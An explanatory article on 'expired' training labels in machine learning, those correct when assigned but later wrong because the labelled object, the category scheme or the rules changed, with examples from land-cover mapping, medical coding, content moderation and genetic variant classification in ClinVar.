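# Training labels that were right when assigned and later became wrong

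## How classifiers use labels, and why dates matter

A classifier is a computer program that sorts things into categories, and most classifiers depend on examples that people have already sorted. The category assigned to an example, whether by a person or from a record, is its label. Some labels are wrong from the start, for instance because a photograph was blurred or the annotator misread it. Researchers call these label noise. Other labels are right at first and become wrong later. A surveyor marks a field as cropland, and then a developer builds houses on it. A hospital files a diagnosis under a code that the next edition of the code book abolishes. A social media company bans a kind of post that its moderators used to allow. In each case the stored label stays the same, but it is now an expired label, meaning one that was correct when assigned and is wrong for its current use.

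Expired labels are harder to catch than label noise because a second annotator checking them when they were assigned would have agreed with them. Finding them requires the date each label describes and the edition of the rules used to assign it, which most datasets lack.

### From labelled examples to a classifier

Suppose a mapping agency wants a program that can tell cropland, forest and built-up land apart in satellite images. Its staff cut the images into 1,000 small squares, or tiles, look at each tile and write down its category. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input (the image) and y is the label. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes a dataset as a list of such pairs and a model as a function that turns inputs into predictions.

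Supervised learning derives that function from the pairs. *The New Associationism* (2026) illustrates it with images labelled "cat" or "non-cat". The system produces an output for an image, a score measures the gap between that output and the label, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal parameters to narrow the gap. After many rounds, the function also gives good answers for images outside the dataset. Nothing in this procedure corrects a wrong label, so if the dataset labels a picture of a housing estate "cropland", training pushes the parameters towards calling housing estates cropland.

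Developers usually call the labels they treat as correct when training or scoring a model "ground truth." The name can mislead, because those labels may themselves come from a classifier. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026), a study of mapping farmland from satellite data, takes its ground truth from the Cropland Data Layer, the U.S. Department of Agriculture's yearly map of the country. The department produces that map with a classifier trained on satellite images and farmers' reports about their own fields.

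The agency trains on some of its 1,000 tiles, say 700, and sets aside the other 300 as a test set to check for overfitting. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model has overfitted if its accuracy is high on the training examples but low on the test examples, meaning that it has learned accidental patterns in the training set along with the real one.

A test set drawn at random from the same collection can't show whether the classifier will handle new years, though, because its labels come from the same years and the same list of categories as the training labels. A good score shows only that the classifier can handle new tiles from those years. The usual theory assumes that the data distribution doesn't change. In the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), for example, the training examples come from a distribution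 that is "unknown, but fixed".

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, built a test that drops this assumption. They divided a dataset into time periods, trained one model on all the data up to the end of each period, and tested every model on every period. The resulting grid shows, for example, how well a model trained on data up to 1970 does on data from 1990. One of their datasets has 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013, which the models classify as male or female. Accuracy on it falls as the gap between the training years and the test years grows. A held-out test from the training years would not have revealed this decline.

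### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers assign a probability to every category. For one tile, the output might be 0.90 for cropland, 0.07 for forest and 0.03 for built-up land. The classifier's answer is then "cropland", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to the category it chooses, is 90%.

A classifier's confidence is useful only if it matches how often the classifier is right, which is called calibration. As *Calibration in One Go* (2026) puts it, among predictions that give a category 90%, that category should be correct 90% of the time. To check this, one collects test predictions with similar confidence and counts how many are right. If 200 test tiles have a confidence near 90% and 180 of the answers are right, the classifier is calibrated at that level. If only 140 are right, its accuracy is 70% and it is overconfident. Valdenegro-Toro considers overconfidence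 worse than underconfidence because it gives the user a false sense of security.

Calibration has limits even when all the labels are good. It describes a batch of predictions, so a single prediction cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated. A calibrated classifier's confidence can also be uninformative. For example, a classifier that is right on 70% of tiles and reports 70% confidence for every tile is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the user find the tiles it got wrong.

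More importantly for expired labels, the check counts a prediction as right if it matches the test label, even if that label is out of date. If the test labels describe the land in 2018, the check establishes calibration for 2018, and a classifier can pass it while being badly overconfident about the land today.

### Writing the date and the scheme into the label

The simplest way to describe what a classifier tries to reproduce is y = f(x): there is a correct label for each input, and f is the rule that assigns it. Written like this, the same x always has the same y. Expired labels are the cases where that fails, and a fuller expression makes room for them:

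y = f(x, t, v)

Here t is the date the label describes, and v is the scheme version, the edition of the code book or policy that the labeler followed. A patch of ground on the edge of a town illustrates the effect of each.

| Date described (t) | Scheme version (v) | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Edition 1 | Cropland |
| 2018 | Edition 2, which splits cropland into arable land and orchard | Orchard |
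| 2024, after houses have gone up | Either edition | Built-up land |

In the table, x is the patch of ground, not a photograph of it. This distinction matters for anything that changes physically. A 2018 photograph of an orchard will always show an orchard, so "cropland" stays correct for that photograph under edition 1. The error arises when someone attaches the 2018 label to a 2024 photograph of the same coordinates. A doctor's note or a social media post does not change once written, so if its correct label changes, the cause is a change in the scheme.

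Practical evidence supports both additions. For t, the cropland study made a separate set of labels for each year from 2018 to 2023, so that every label described the same year as the satellite data paired with it. For v, *CoPE* (2025), a small language model for labelling online content, was trained on policies that contradict one another. Identical content therefore carries different labels under different policies, and no classifier could get them all right from the content alone. Raters had to agree at least 90% of the time on what each policy implied, so annotators' carelessness cannot explain much of the disagreement between labels.

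Labels that became wrong should be distinguished from labels that were wrong from the start but corrected only later. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (Paramitha, Feng and Massacci, 2025) studies classifiers that look for security flaws in software. Code is labelled safe until somebody discovers a flaw in it, which can take years. But the code was flawed all along, so the old label was label noise that nobody could yet detect. In such cases it matters when someone wrote the label down. This date, the recording time, may differ from the date the label describes. Banks face a milder form of this problem when a customer's complaint confirms a fraud weeks after the payment.

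The usual datasets in that field hold only the final labels, so a model meant to represent an earlier year trains on later discoveries. Paramitha and colleagues rebuilt four datasets as timelines, with the labels available at each date, and trained five models on them. Performance rose and fell from year to year with no consistent trend, although models that were really learning should have improved as evidence accumulated.

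Most datasets make this kind of reconstruction impossible because they store only x and y. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 datasets that researchers commonly use to compare models on tabular data. They judged that 53 might drift with time, since their makers had collected the data over a period. Only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date. On new datasets that did have dates, splitting by time gave a different ranking of methods from splitting at random.

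Labels need a scheme version as well as a timestamp. Holzinger and Colletti record more than most by storing each example as (x, y, t), where t is the timestamp, but they don't include the scheme version. Dates and scheme versions are both metadata, which *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) defines as data about data, including who made an item, when and how. Some datasets come with a datasheet, a document describing the whole collection, which can name the code book that the annotators used. This is little help if the collection mixes labels from several editions and doesn't record the edition for each label.

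### Concept drift, label shift and input shift

Researchers have a standard vocabulary for data that changes over time, and it overlaps with the subject of expired labels without matching it. It starts from the joint probability of inputs and labels, which one can factor in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y) is how common each label is. P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x|y) is the probability of an input given the label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts students' answers, groups changes by which of these probabilities they affect.

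- **Input shift**, which most authors call covariate shift, is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. The agency starts to map a region with smaller fields, and a field is still a field.
- **Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. Towns grow, so more tiles are built-up land, but houses look as they did before. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, give the examples of diagnoses, whose frequencies vary by time and place, and of social media posts, whose topics follow trends.
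- **Concept drift** is a change in P(y|x): the same input now goes with a different label. When edition 2 splits cropland, an image that used to go with "cropland" goes with "orchard".

Label shift can lower a classifier's accuracy even when every label is still correct. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of cropland tiles and 70% of built-up tiles right. If one tile in ten is built-up, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70, or 92.5%. If four in ten are built-up, its accuracy falls to 85%. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that this can trigger false alarms in tools that monitor the error rate for concept drift. They recommend monitoring the accuracy within each category (here 95% and 70%), which a change in proportions doesn't affect.

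The categories also overlap. Suppose bare brown ground appears in 20% of cropland tiles and 80% of building-site tiles, and building sites make up 5% of the land. A brown tile then has about a 17% chance of being a building site. If building sites grow to 20% of the land, the chance rises to 50%. P(y|x) has changed a lot, even though no label has become wrong and "cropland" and "building site" still mean the same things. So a measured change in P(y|x) does not prove that old labels have become wrong.

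A label can also expire without concept drift. If a label from 2018 is attached to a photograph from 2024, the two may not match, even though the true relation between images and land has not changed. The defect is in that particular record, whereas concept drift is a change in the probabilities relating images to labels.

Authors also disagree on the terms. The study of student software counts a change as concept drift only if P(x) stays the same. The *Frouros* paper (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, allows P(x) to change as well. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change*, count any change in P(x, y), which would include all three items on the list above.

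"Label drift" is the most misleading of these phrases. In the literature it usually means a change in P(y), also called label shift, but it sounds like a name for labels that expire. *Frouros* equates label drift with label shift, and Holzinger and Colletti use it for a change in how frequent the classes are. Li and colleagues do the same, but also apply it to annotators whose standards slip over time. A tool that monitors label drift in the usual sense will therefore miss many expired labels. If a platform rewrites its harassment rule so that 50 posts newly count as harassment and another 50 no longer do, 100 labels become wrong but the share of harassment stays the same.

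Concept drift gets less attention than its difficulty would suggest. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of 136 academic and industry publications, found that no more than 5% of them gave concept drift as a reason for monitoring.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence on expired labels comes from three fields. One is satellite mapping, which turns images of the Earth into maps of land cover or plant species. People make the labels by visiting sites or inspecting images, which is so costly that map-makers often reuse old labels with new images. *Reducing the labeling burden in time-series mapping using Common Ground* (Singh, Slingsby and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy can then fall over time, especially where the landscape changes quickly. In this field, mostly t changes.

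Medical coding translates a patient's records into standard codes, which hospitals use for billing and health agencies use for statistics. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose tenth revision has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes. *Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026) describes how the US authorities add and retire codes every year, and how a whole new revision replaces the old one at longer intervals. These updates change the codes but not the patient's record.

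Content moderation means deciding which posts break a platform's rules. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the traditional pipeline, in which the company writes a policy, human annotators label posts according to it, and engineers train a classifier on the labeled posts. The classifier therefore reproduces the policy as it stood when the annotators labeled the posts. A category can keep its name while its definition is rewritten several times, so the label alone doesn't show which definition the annotators used. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system built around a library of past decisions. After each policy revision, the moderators search for the cases it might affect, reread them and correct the labels by hand.

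## Three ways a correct label becomes wrong

The formula y = f(x, t, v) gives an exact definition of an expired label. Suppose someone assigned the label y to an object x at date t₀ under edition v₀, and someone else now needs a label for date t₁ under edition v₁. The label is expired for that use if

y = f(x, t₀, v₀) and y ≠ f(x, t₁, v₁).

An expired label was correct when assigned, but a different label is correct for the present use. Age alone doesn't make a label expire. The label "lake" from 1990 is still correct if the lake is still there and mapmakers still define lakes the same way. A moderator's label from last Tuesday has expired if the company changed its policy on Wednesday and the new policy calls for a different label.

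Three kinds of change can have this effect:

- **Object change:** the thing labelled has itself changed, as when a field becomes a housing estate.
- **Scheme change:** the editors of the code book have revised the list of categories by splitting, merging, renaming or deleting some of them.
- **Rule change:** the category keeps its name, but someone has rewritten the criteria for belonging to it.

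Object change comes from a change in t, while scheme change and rule change come from a change in v. Scheme change is easier to catch than rule change because the old label is often missing from the new list, so checking against that list will find it. After a rule change, the old label is still on the list and passes the check. One revision can make both changes. Suppose the editors give orchards their own category and keep the name "cropland" for everything else it covered. This adds an entry to the list but also narrows the criteria for "cropland", so an orchard's old "cropland" label passes the check even though it is now wrong.

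### Why an expired label misleads

The argument that an expired label does harm has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The label was correct when someone assigned it.
2. Since then the object, the list of categories or the criteria have changed, so that a different label is now correct.
3. Someone now uses the label as if it described the present.
4. Therefore the label misleads that person.

The second premise needs its final clause. A farmer who switches from wheat to barley has changed the field, but "cropland" is still right.

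The third premise deserves the most scrutiny because no error arises without it. The statement "this 2015 image shows forest" stays true whatever later happens to the land, as does the label on the 2018 orchard photograph. Because the image and its label both refer to 2015, a classifier can still learn from them what forest looks like from above.

The error begins when a person or script pairs the old label with something newer, such as an image from 2024, a revised code book or a rewritten policy. Often nobody decides to do this. A script matches labels by coordinates or patient number and writes the old label next to the new material. If the file has no dates, whoever opens it will probably read "forest" as "this place is forest now", assuming the third premise without noticing.

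Whether a label has expired depends on how it is used. The same label can be expired for a team mapping today's forests and sound for a team working out how much forest the region had in 2015. A user who misapplies a label that is still true is partly at fault, but so is whoever stored it without its date or edition, because the user then can't tell which uses are safe.

Putting a label back with its original input fully fixes the error only after an object change. After a scheme change or a rule change, the label is still with its original input and is still correct under the old edition, but a classifier trained on the pair will learn the old edition. Someone has to convert the label or reread the original text to assign a new one.

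### A field, a diagnosis code and a post

In June 2018 a surveyor labels a tile "cropland", and in 2021 a developer builds houses on it. In 2024 the mapping agency buys new images and attaches the 2018 labels to them to save the cost of another survey. The tile's label is still correct for the 2018 image but wrong for the 2024 one. A classifier trained on the 2024 image with this label learns the wrong category, and a classifier tested on it is marked wrong for a correct answer. If 40 of 1,000 test tiles have changed like this and a classifier labels all 1,000 new images correctly, its measured accuracy is 96%.

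For the second case, suppose edition 1 of a code book has one code for a broken forearm, and edition 2 replaces it with separate codes for left and right. A patient broke her left forearm the year before the revision, and the hospital coded it correctly under edition 1. The old code is still a correct record of a broken forearm, and anyone counting all broken forearms can add it to the two new codes. But it can't be used for anything that needs the side, such as training a classifier to choose between the new codes. A conversion table can't fix this, because the old code could correspond to either new one. Someone has to check the doctor's note, and if the doctor didn't record the side, the label can't be repaired. If the revision had instead merged separate left and right codes into one, a table could convert every old label. Real revisions of medical codes include both splits and mergers.

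In the third case, a label becomes wrong because a policy changes. In April a user of a platform posts where a private person works. The platform's policy allows this, so a moderator labels the post "allowed". In September the company bans such posts. The label is still a correct record of the April decision, and if the user later appeals against a penalty for the post, the appeal should be judged by that label. But the label is now wrong for training or testing the current filter. This is the hardest of the three cases to spot, because the text hasn't changed and "allowed" is a valid label under both policies. If the company drops the ban a year later, "allowed" is right again, so the valid period of a label can have a gap in it.

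### Error rates that vary with time

Label noise differs from expiry because a noisy label was never correct. The two are easy to confuse when the amount of noise changes over time. Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise*, study data in which each person has a sequence of labels, one per time step, whose accuracy can vary over time. For example, people report their own drinking more accurately in some seasons than in others, and clinicians may write less reliable notes when a ward is busy.

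Nagaraj and colleagues describe label errors with a table of probabilities, Q(t), that depends on the time. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that someone records label j at time t when the true label is i. As an invented example, nurses might record 5% of deteriorating patients as "stable" on a quiet night and 25% on a busy one. The true label can also change, as when a patient recovers, but Q(t) compares each recorded label with the truth at the same time step. It therefore counts "stable" as an error if the patient was deteriorating when the nurse wrote it, but not if the label was right then and expired later.

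If Q(t) is known, training can allow for it. Suppose that on a busy night nurses chart 25% of deteriorating patients as "stable" and never make the opposite mistake. If a classifier gives a patient an 80% chance of deteriorating, the chance that the nurse writes "stable" is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 40%. Training compares this 40%, instead of the classifier's own 20%, with the nurse's label, so the classifier is penalized less when that label is "stable". Nagaraj and colleagues prove that, in expectation, training on the noisy labels this way gives the same classifier as training on the true ones. Since Q(t) is usually unknown, they also give a method for estimating it from the data.

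Replacing the time with the label's age doesn't make the method fit expired labels, because two of its assumptions can fail. The method assumes that, for a given true label, mistakes don't depend on the input. But developers build on fields beside towns far more often than on remote ones, so expired labels are concentrated in places that look alike. The method also assumes that the right label is always more likely than all the wrong ones together. But after a company bans a common type of post, most of the posts that are now banned may still have the old label "allowed". A split category doesn't fit in the table at all, because the old label is no longer on the list of labels.

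Benchmarks for time-varying noise don't test for expired labels either. *TimeLAVA* (2026), which describes a way to value time-series data for training, lists tired annotators and drifting sensors among the reasons label quality changes. Its experiments use existing datasets, treat the original labels as ground truth, and corrupt stretches of them with a probability that varies over time. The original labels stay correct throughout, so a method can do well on this test without being tested on any expired labels.

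### Annotators whose judgement shifts

Sometimes the person assigning the labels changes while the object and the written rules stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies systems that decide when to pass a case to a human, who may be tired. In its notation, the probability of the expert's answer, Pₜ(m|x), can change over time, while the probability of the true label given the input, P(y|x), does not.

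The shifts can be large. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. That is about 283 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women instead of 173. The definition of cancer did not change during the morning, so the extra false alarms are label noise. Mou and colleagues also reanalysed a set of everyday images labelled by online workers, and found that nine workers who had passed the attention checks lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions.

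A changing standard is different from inconsistency, as one small experiment shows. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, had two annotators judge passages, among other things for whether the habit was annoying. Each annotator's work included 80 hidden repeats. The first annotator gave the same label both times on 61 of them, and the second on 67. The first showed little sign of a moving standard, since three labels changed to "annoying" and four changed away from it. The second called 5.6% of the 2026 items annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a later batch, labelled on a different day, and the rate was flat within each batch. The second annotator's standard therefore seems to have moved, but a check on repeats alone would have pointed to the first.

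Inconsistent labels can also follow a pattern that isn't drift. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person labelled the parts of Sumerian texts by function in several separate runs. The sequence of functions was much the same in each run, but shifted by one part from run to run.

Agreement between annotators is a weaker clue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) points to a collection of texts in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá whose creators saw agreement fall from batch to batch but didn't investigate why. Tiredness would explain the drop, but so would new staff or harder texts. Relabelling the same items is a more direct test. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels each person gave the same texts before and after a long annotation task. Judging by its title, annotators' judgement may instead improve with practice, which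 would make the early labels less reliable.

Whether a shift in judgement is noise or a rule change depends on what makes a label correct. A tumour is there or it isn't, whatever the radiologist thinks, so a radiologist whose judgement drifts produces noise. But only human judgement settles whether a passage is annoying or a joke is harassment. If one moderator becomes stricter while the rest of the team does not, that moderator's new labels are noise. If the whole team comes to read "harassment" more broadly, and supervisors approve, the rule has changed, and old labels that were right under the old reading are now wrong. Because nobody wrote the change down, there is no edition number to record.

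### Labels overturned by new evidence

Genetic variants are the hardest case for the definition. A variant is a difference between a person's DNA and a reference sequence. Laboratories that test patients sort variants into five categories: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. Many laboratories send their classifications to ClinVar, a free public archive created by the US National Institutes of Health. According to ClinVar, its staff change a classification only when someone submits a new one, and they keep the earlier version when a laboratory updates its record. Researchers can therefore count how often labels change, but two groups that counted got very different answers.

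Harrison and Rehm (2019), in *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?*, found that laboratories had revised 0.79% of their own classifications. Sharo, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time*, looked at genes for inherited metabolic disorders, which hospitals screen for in newborns, and found that 22% of variants had changed category.

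| | Harrison and Rehm | Sharo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One laboratory's classification of a variant | One variant, with all its submissions combined |
| What counts as a change | The laboratory revises its own category | The combined category or its review stars change |
| Period | January 2016 to July 2019 | April 2014 to December 2020 |
| Coverage | Everything submitted under the five standard categories | Variants in 80 genes |
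| Changed | 4,501 of 571,850 | 3,772 of 16,857 |

The review stars account for much of the gap. ClinVar gives a variant more stars when its classification has better support, such as agreement among several laboratories. Suppose laboratory A submits "pathogenic" in 2016 and laboratory B agrees in 2017, which raises the variant from one star to two. In 2018 laboratory C submits "benign", and the combined category becomes "conflicting". Sharo and colleagues would count one of one variants as changed. Harrison and Rehm would count none of the three laboratories' labels as changed, because no laboratory revised its own.

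The 22% is therefore an overestimate of how many labels went wrong. Of the 4,917 variants that began as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, 34% changed category, but more than three-quarters of those changes were towards stronger evidence of disease. The most common change was gaining a second star. Only 8% of the 4,917 moved towards weaker evidence.

The 0.79% is probably too low. Some of those classifications had been in the archive for only a few weeks when the count ended, and laboratories don't always revisit their classifications. Sharo and colleagues noticed that the original submitter very rarely changed a label, and that nearly all the reclassifications happened because someone else submitted a conflicting label. Most variants have only one submitter. According to *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026),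 a statement from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, 78% of the more than 4 million variants in ClinVar come from a single laboratory.

The choice of unit matters in other studies too. *Reclassification Is All You Missed* (Ravi, Nie and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of people tested for hereditary cancer, in which the laboratory reclassified 7.7% of the different uncertain variants it had found. Those variants accounted for 24.9% of the uncertain results it had reported to patients, because most of them occurred in more than one person. Studies also disagree about how often databases revise their labels. Earlier work reported similar rates for ClinVar and a commercial rival, the Human Gene Mutation Database, but Sharo and colleagues found that ClinVar's disease-causing labels changed six times as often.

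#### Was the label ever correct?

Whether new evidence shows that a label has become wrong or was always wrong depends on what the label means. "Pathogenic" means that a variant causes disease, and new evidence doesn't change whether it does. The label was almost certainly wrong from the start for one variant in the gene *MMAB*, which entered ClinVar as pathogenic in 2016. It was based on articles from 2002 and 2006 about two patients with a severe metabolic disease. Each patient also had two other variants in the same gene, so any of the three might have caused the disease. Later surveys showed that about 1% of copies of the gene in people of African ancestry carry the variant. A child needs two faulty copies to fall ill, so if the label were right, about 1 in 10,000 births in this group (0.01 × 0.01) would have the disease. The actual rate is below 1 in 50,000, and it isn't higher among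 people of African ancestry. Researchers also found an apparently healthy man with two copies of the variant.

Sharo and colleagues applied the same reasoning on a larger scale, looking for disease-causing combinations of variants in 2,504 adults who had been well enough to sign a consent form. Fewer than one person was expected to have any of the disorders. By ClinVar's labels, eight people had such combinations in 2014 and one did in 2020. Eleven variants accounted for these apparent cases over the years, and ten of them have since lost their pathogenic label. For most, as for the *MMAB* variant, a laboratory had seen the variant in a sick person and submitted it on thin evidence.

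Such labels are label noise that went unnoticed for years, like the undiscovered flaws in software. They are easy to mistake for expired labels because a second geneticist reading the same articles in 2006 might well have agreed with the first. Their agreement would have shown that the label was reasonable, but it could still have been false.

"Uncertain significance" means that the evidence so far doesn't settle whether a variant causes disease. Mighton and colleagues put the range at a 10% to 90% probability that it does. This label can be correct in 2017 and wrong in 2020. In December 2020, a variant in the gene *ASS1* had one "uncertain" classification from 2017 and five later ones of benign or likely benign, counting only laboratories that had stated their criteria. The 2017 label may have been fair when assigned, but it was enough to keep the variant listed as "conflicting" three years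 later. Sharo and colleagues call such leftovers "zombie" classifications. If the label describes the state of the evidence, it expired because the evidence changed, which is a case of object change.

Under guidelines from 2015, "likely pathogenic" means that a variant is more than 90% likely to cause disease. If the label is well calibrated, up to a tenth of these variants will turn out harmless, and those variants were not necessarily mislabelled. Calibration can only be checked across the whole group. Harrison and Rehm found that when laboratories moved likely pathogenic variants to a firm "pathogenic" or "benign", 625 of 627 became "pathogenic". Their pessimistic estimate of the pathogenic share was 83.8%, which also counted variants moved back to "uncertain" and assumed that most of those would prove benign. Both figures are based on the 2.2% of likely pathogenic labels that had been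 revised.

On this reading, most of the revisions Harrison and Rehm counted were not corrections of mistakes. Of the 4,501, 2,584 began as "uncertain" and moved towards disease-causing or harmless, and another 1,551 went from "likely" disease-causing or harmless to definitely so. Only 19 switched between disease-causing and harmless, about 1 in 30,000 of all classifications. The remaining 347 became less certain, and Harrison and Rehm say that someone would have to examine the reasons to tell whether the change came from new evidence or a second look at the old evidence.

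#### Rule changes that look like new evidence

Some of these revisions involve no new facts about the variant. In *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) re-examined 72 uncertain variants in the gene behind Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder that can cause the aorta to tear. Using a guideline specific to the gene, they reclassified 29 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. They then applied criteria published in January 2024, which give more weight to a patient's symptoms, and reclassified 16 of the remaining 43 as likely pathogenic.

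Under the points system, a variant with 0 to 5 points is uncertain, and one with 6 to 9 is likely pathogenic. One of the 16 had three pieces of evidence that it was pathogenic: it was rare, it was a type of change that usually does harm in this gene, and the patient's symptoms fitted the disease. Under the old criteria, each was worth 1 point, so the variant was correctly labelled uncertain with a total of 3. The new criteria give 5 points for the symptoms, which raises the total to 7 and makes the variant likely pathogenic. The evidence stayed the same, so the label became wrong through a rule change.

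The scheme for labeling genetic variants may also change. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues tested a draft standard that splits "uncertain significance" into high, mid and low. They sent laboratories 30 variants along with the evidence for each. For 28 of them, more than 90% of the answers agreed on whether the variant was disease-causing, uncertain or harmless. On the full seven-level scale, agreement fell below 80% for four variants. If the standard is adopted, an old "uncertain" label will not show which of the three levels it belongs to, just as the old forearm code didn't show the side.

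Telling these causes apart requires knowing what evidence a laboratory had when it assigned the label, and the archive often doesn't show that. *A Pilot Meta-research on Evolving Evidence Behind Genetic Variant (Re)Classification* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked 339 citations that laboratories had given to support their classifications of seven variants in the breast cancer genes *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*. In 41 cases the cited publication didn't mention the variant, and in another 99 it mentioned the variant without classifying it. One variant had been listed as "pathogenic" in ClinVar since around 2010, but no publication supported that until 2018. The laboratory may have had unpublished data that justified the label, or it may have guessed correctly.

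## When the thing labelled changes: land cover and maps

Old land cover labels are easier to check than old labels for genetic variants, because anyone who doubts one can look at the place again. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days. Map-makers still train on outdated labels because reusing an old map takes less work than rechecking it.

### Old maps under new images

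Some labels for land-cover classifiers come from field surveys. In LUCAS, a survey run by the European Union's statistical office, surveyors have visited points on a regular grid every three years since 2006 and recorded what covers the ground, choosing from up to 82 categories. Other labels come from existing maps. The National Land Cover Database (NLCD), which the US Geological Survey produces from satellite images, divides the contiguous United States into 30-metre cells and gives each one of 16 categories, such as evergreen forest, cultivated crops or open water.

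A program turns such a map into labels by copying its categories onto the image pixels at the same coordinates, even if the image is years newer than the map. *High-resolution land cover change from low-resolution labels* (2021) describes a contest whose organisers supplied aerial photographs of Maryland from 2013 and 2017 along with NLCD labels from 2013 and 2016. Wherever the land changed category between the 2016 map and the 2017 photograph, the newest label was already out of date. The labels were also coarse, with each one covering 900 of the photographs' 1-metre-wide pixels.

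Images and their land cover maps used to differ in date partly because NLCD did not cover every year. *Geospatial Diffusion for Land Cover Imperviousness Change Forecasting* (2025) lists nine editions between 2001 and 2021, two or three years apart, so an image from 2010 had no map for that year. The newer Annual NLCD has a map for every year from 1985 to 2024. *ChronoEarth-492K* (2026), a collection of satellite images for training and testing models, pairs each image with the Annual NLCD map for the same year.

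Construction usually makes a land cover label wrong permanently, while clearing or fire may make it wrong only temporarily. If a fire kills a stand of pines, a cell labelled "evergreen forest" may be barren land the next year, then grassland, then shrub, and forest again decades later. The original label is wrong for images taken in between, but right again for images taken after the forest has grown back.

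### How many labels expire

The share of labels that have become wrong depends on how much land changes category each year. The table gives this share for four example rates, assuming that every place is equally likely to change and none changes back.

| Land changing category each year | Expired after 5 years | Expired after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
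| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% |

Road maps go out of date relatively slowly. *Beyond Road Extraction* (Bastani and Madden, 2021) gives figures of 30,000 km of new road a year in the United States and 12 million km of existing road. That is 0.25% a year, so a street map that was complete ten years ago would now lack about 2.5% of the network.

The rate also depends on how finely the categories divide the land. *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (Lisaius, Keshav and colleagues, 2026) describes a region where farmers alternate groundnuts and millet from one year to the next. On a field that follows this pattern, the label "groundnut" from 2018 is wrong in 2019, right in 2020 and wrong again in 2021, while "cropland" is right throughout. Training a classifier on 2019 images of such fields with the 2018 labels would teach it to label millet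 as groundnut.

It is hard to measure how often land cover labels become wrong because the land has changed. Counting the cells whose category differs between two editions of a map such as Annual NLCD also counts some classifier mistakes as changes. Suppose each edition is right about 90% of cells and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the other. The two would then disagree about at least 18% of cells (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) even where no land had changed, which is far more than a real change of 5%. Real maps share some of their mistakes, so the false disagreement would be lower, but not zero.

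Singh and colleagues show that the number of grassland points fell between the 2015 and 2018 LUCAS field surveys, while woodland and cropland points rose. Such totals can understate the change. If 300 points went from grassland to cropland and 250 went the other way, the totals would move by only 50, although 550 labels had become wrong. Finding those labels requires comparing the surveys point by point.

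The way surveyors record labels can also change. In the Senegal data, 77.8% of groundnut fields were recorded with a second crop in 2018, none in 2019, and 11.1% in 2021. Lisaius and colleagues suspect that the surveyors worked differently from year to year.

An average rate also doesn't show where the expired labels are. At a rate of 0.5% a year, about 490 of 10,000 tiles would have expired labels after ten years. If 200 of those were among the 500 tiles on the edges of towns, 40% of the labels there would be wrong, compared with 3% elsewhere. A classifier trained on these tiles could learn to label new housing estates as cropland with high confidence.

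### Are older maps less accurate?

Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023), in *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, compared the age and accuracy of 11 public maps in eight countries. They first made 3,386 new reference points. At least two people examined satellite images of each point from across a growing season, without knowing what any map showed there, and the team kept only the points on which everyone agreed. Each country's points are valid for a stated period, such as February 2019 to January 2020 for Kenya.

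They then plotted each map's scores against the number of years between the map and the reference points. The values they label "R²" are −0.42 for accuracy, −0.32 for precision (the share of mapped cropland that is cropland), 0.05 for recall (the share of real cropland that the map shows) and −0.18 for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

These values are almost certainly Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. A squared correlation can't be negative, and Kerner and colleagues say they report r for a neighbouring set of plots. Squaring the values gives the share of the variation in scores that is associated with age, which is about 18% for accuracy, 10% for precision and 3% for F1.

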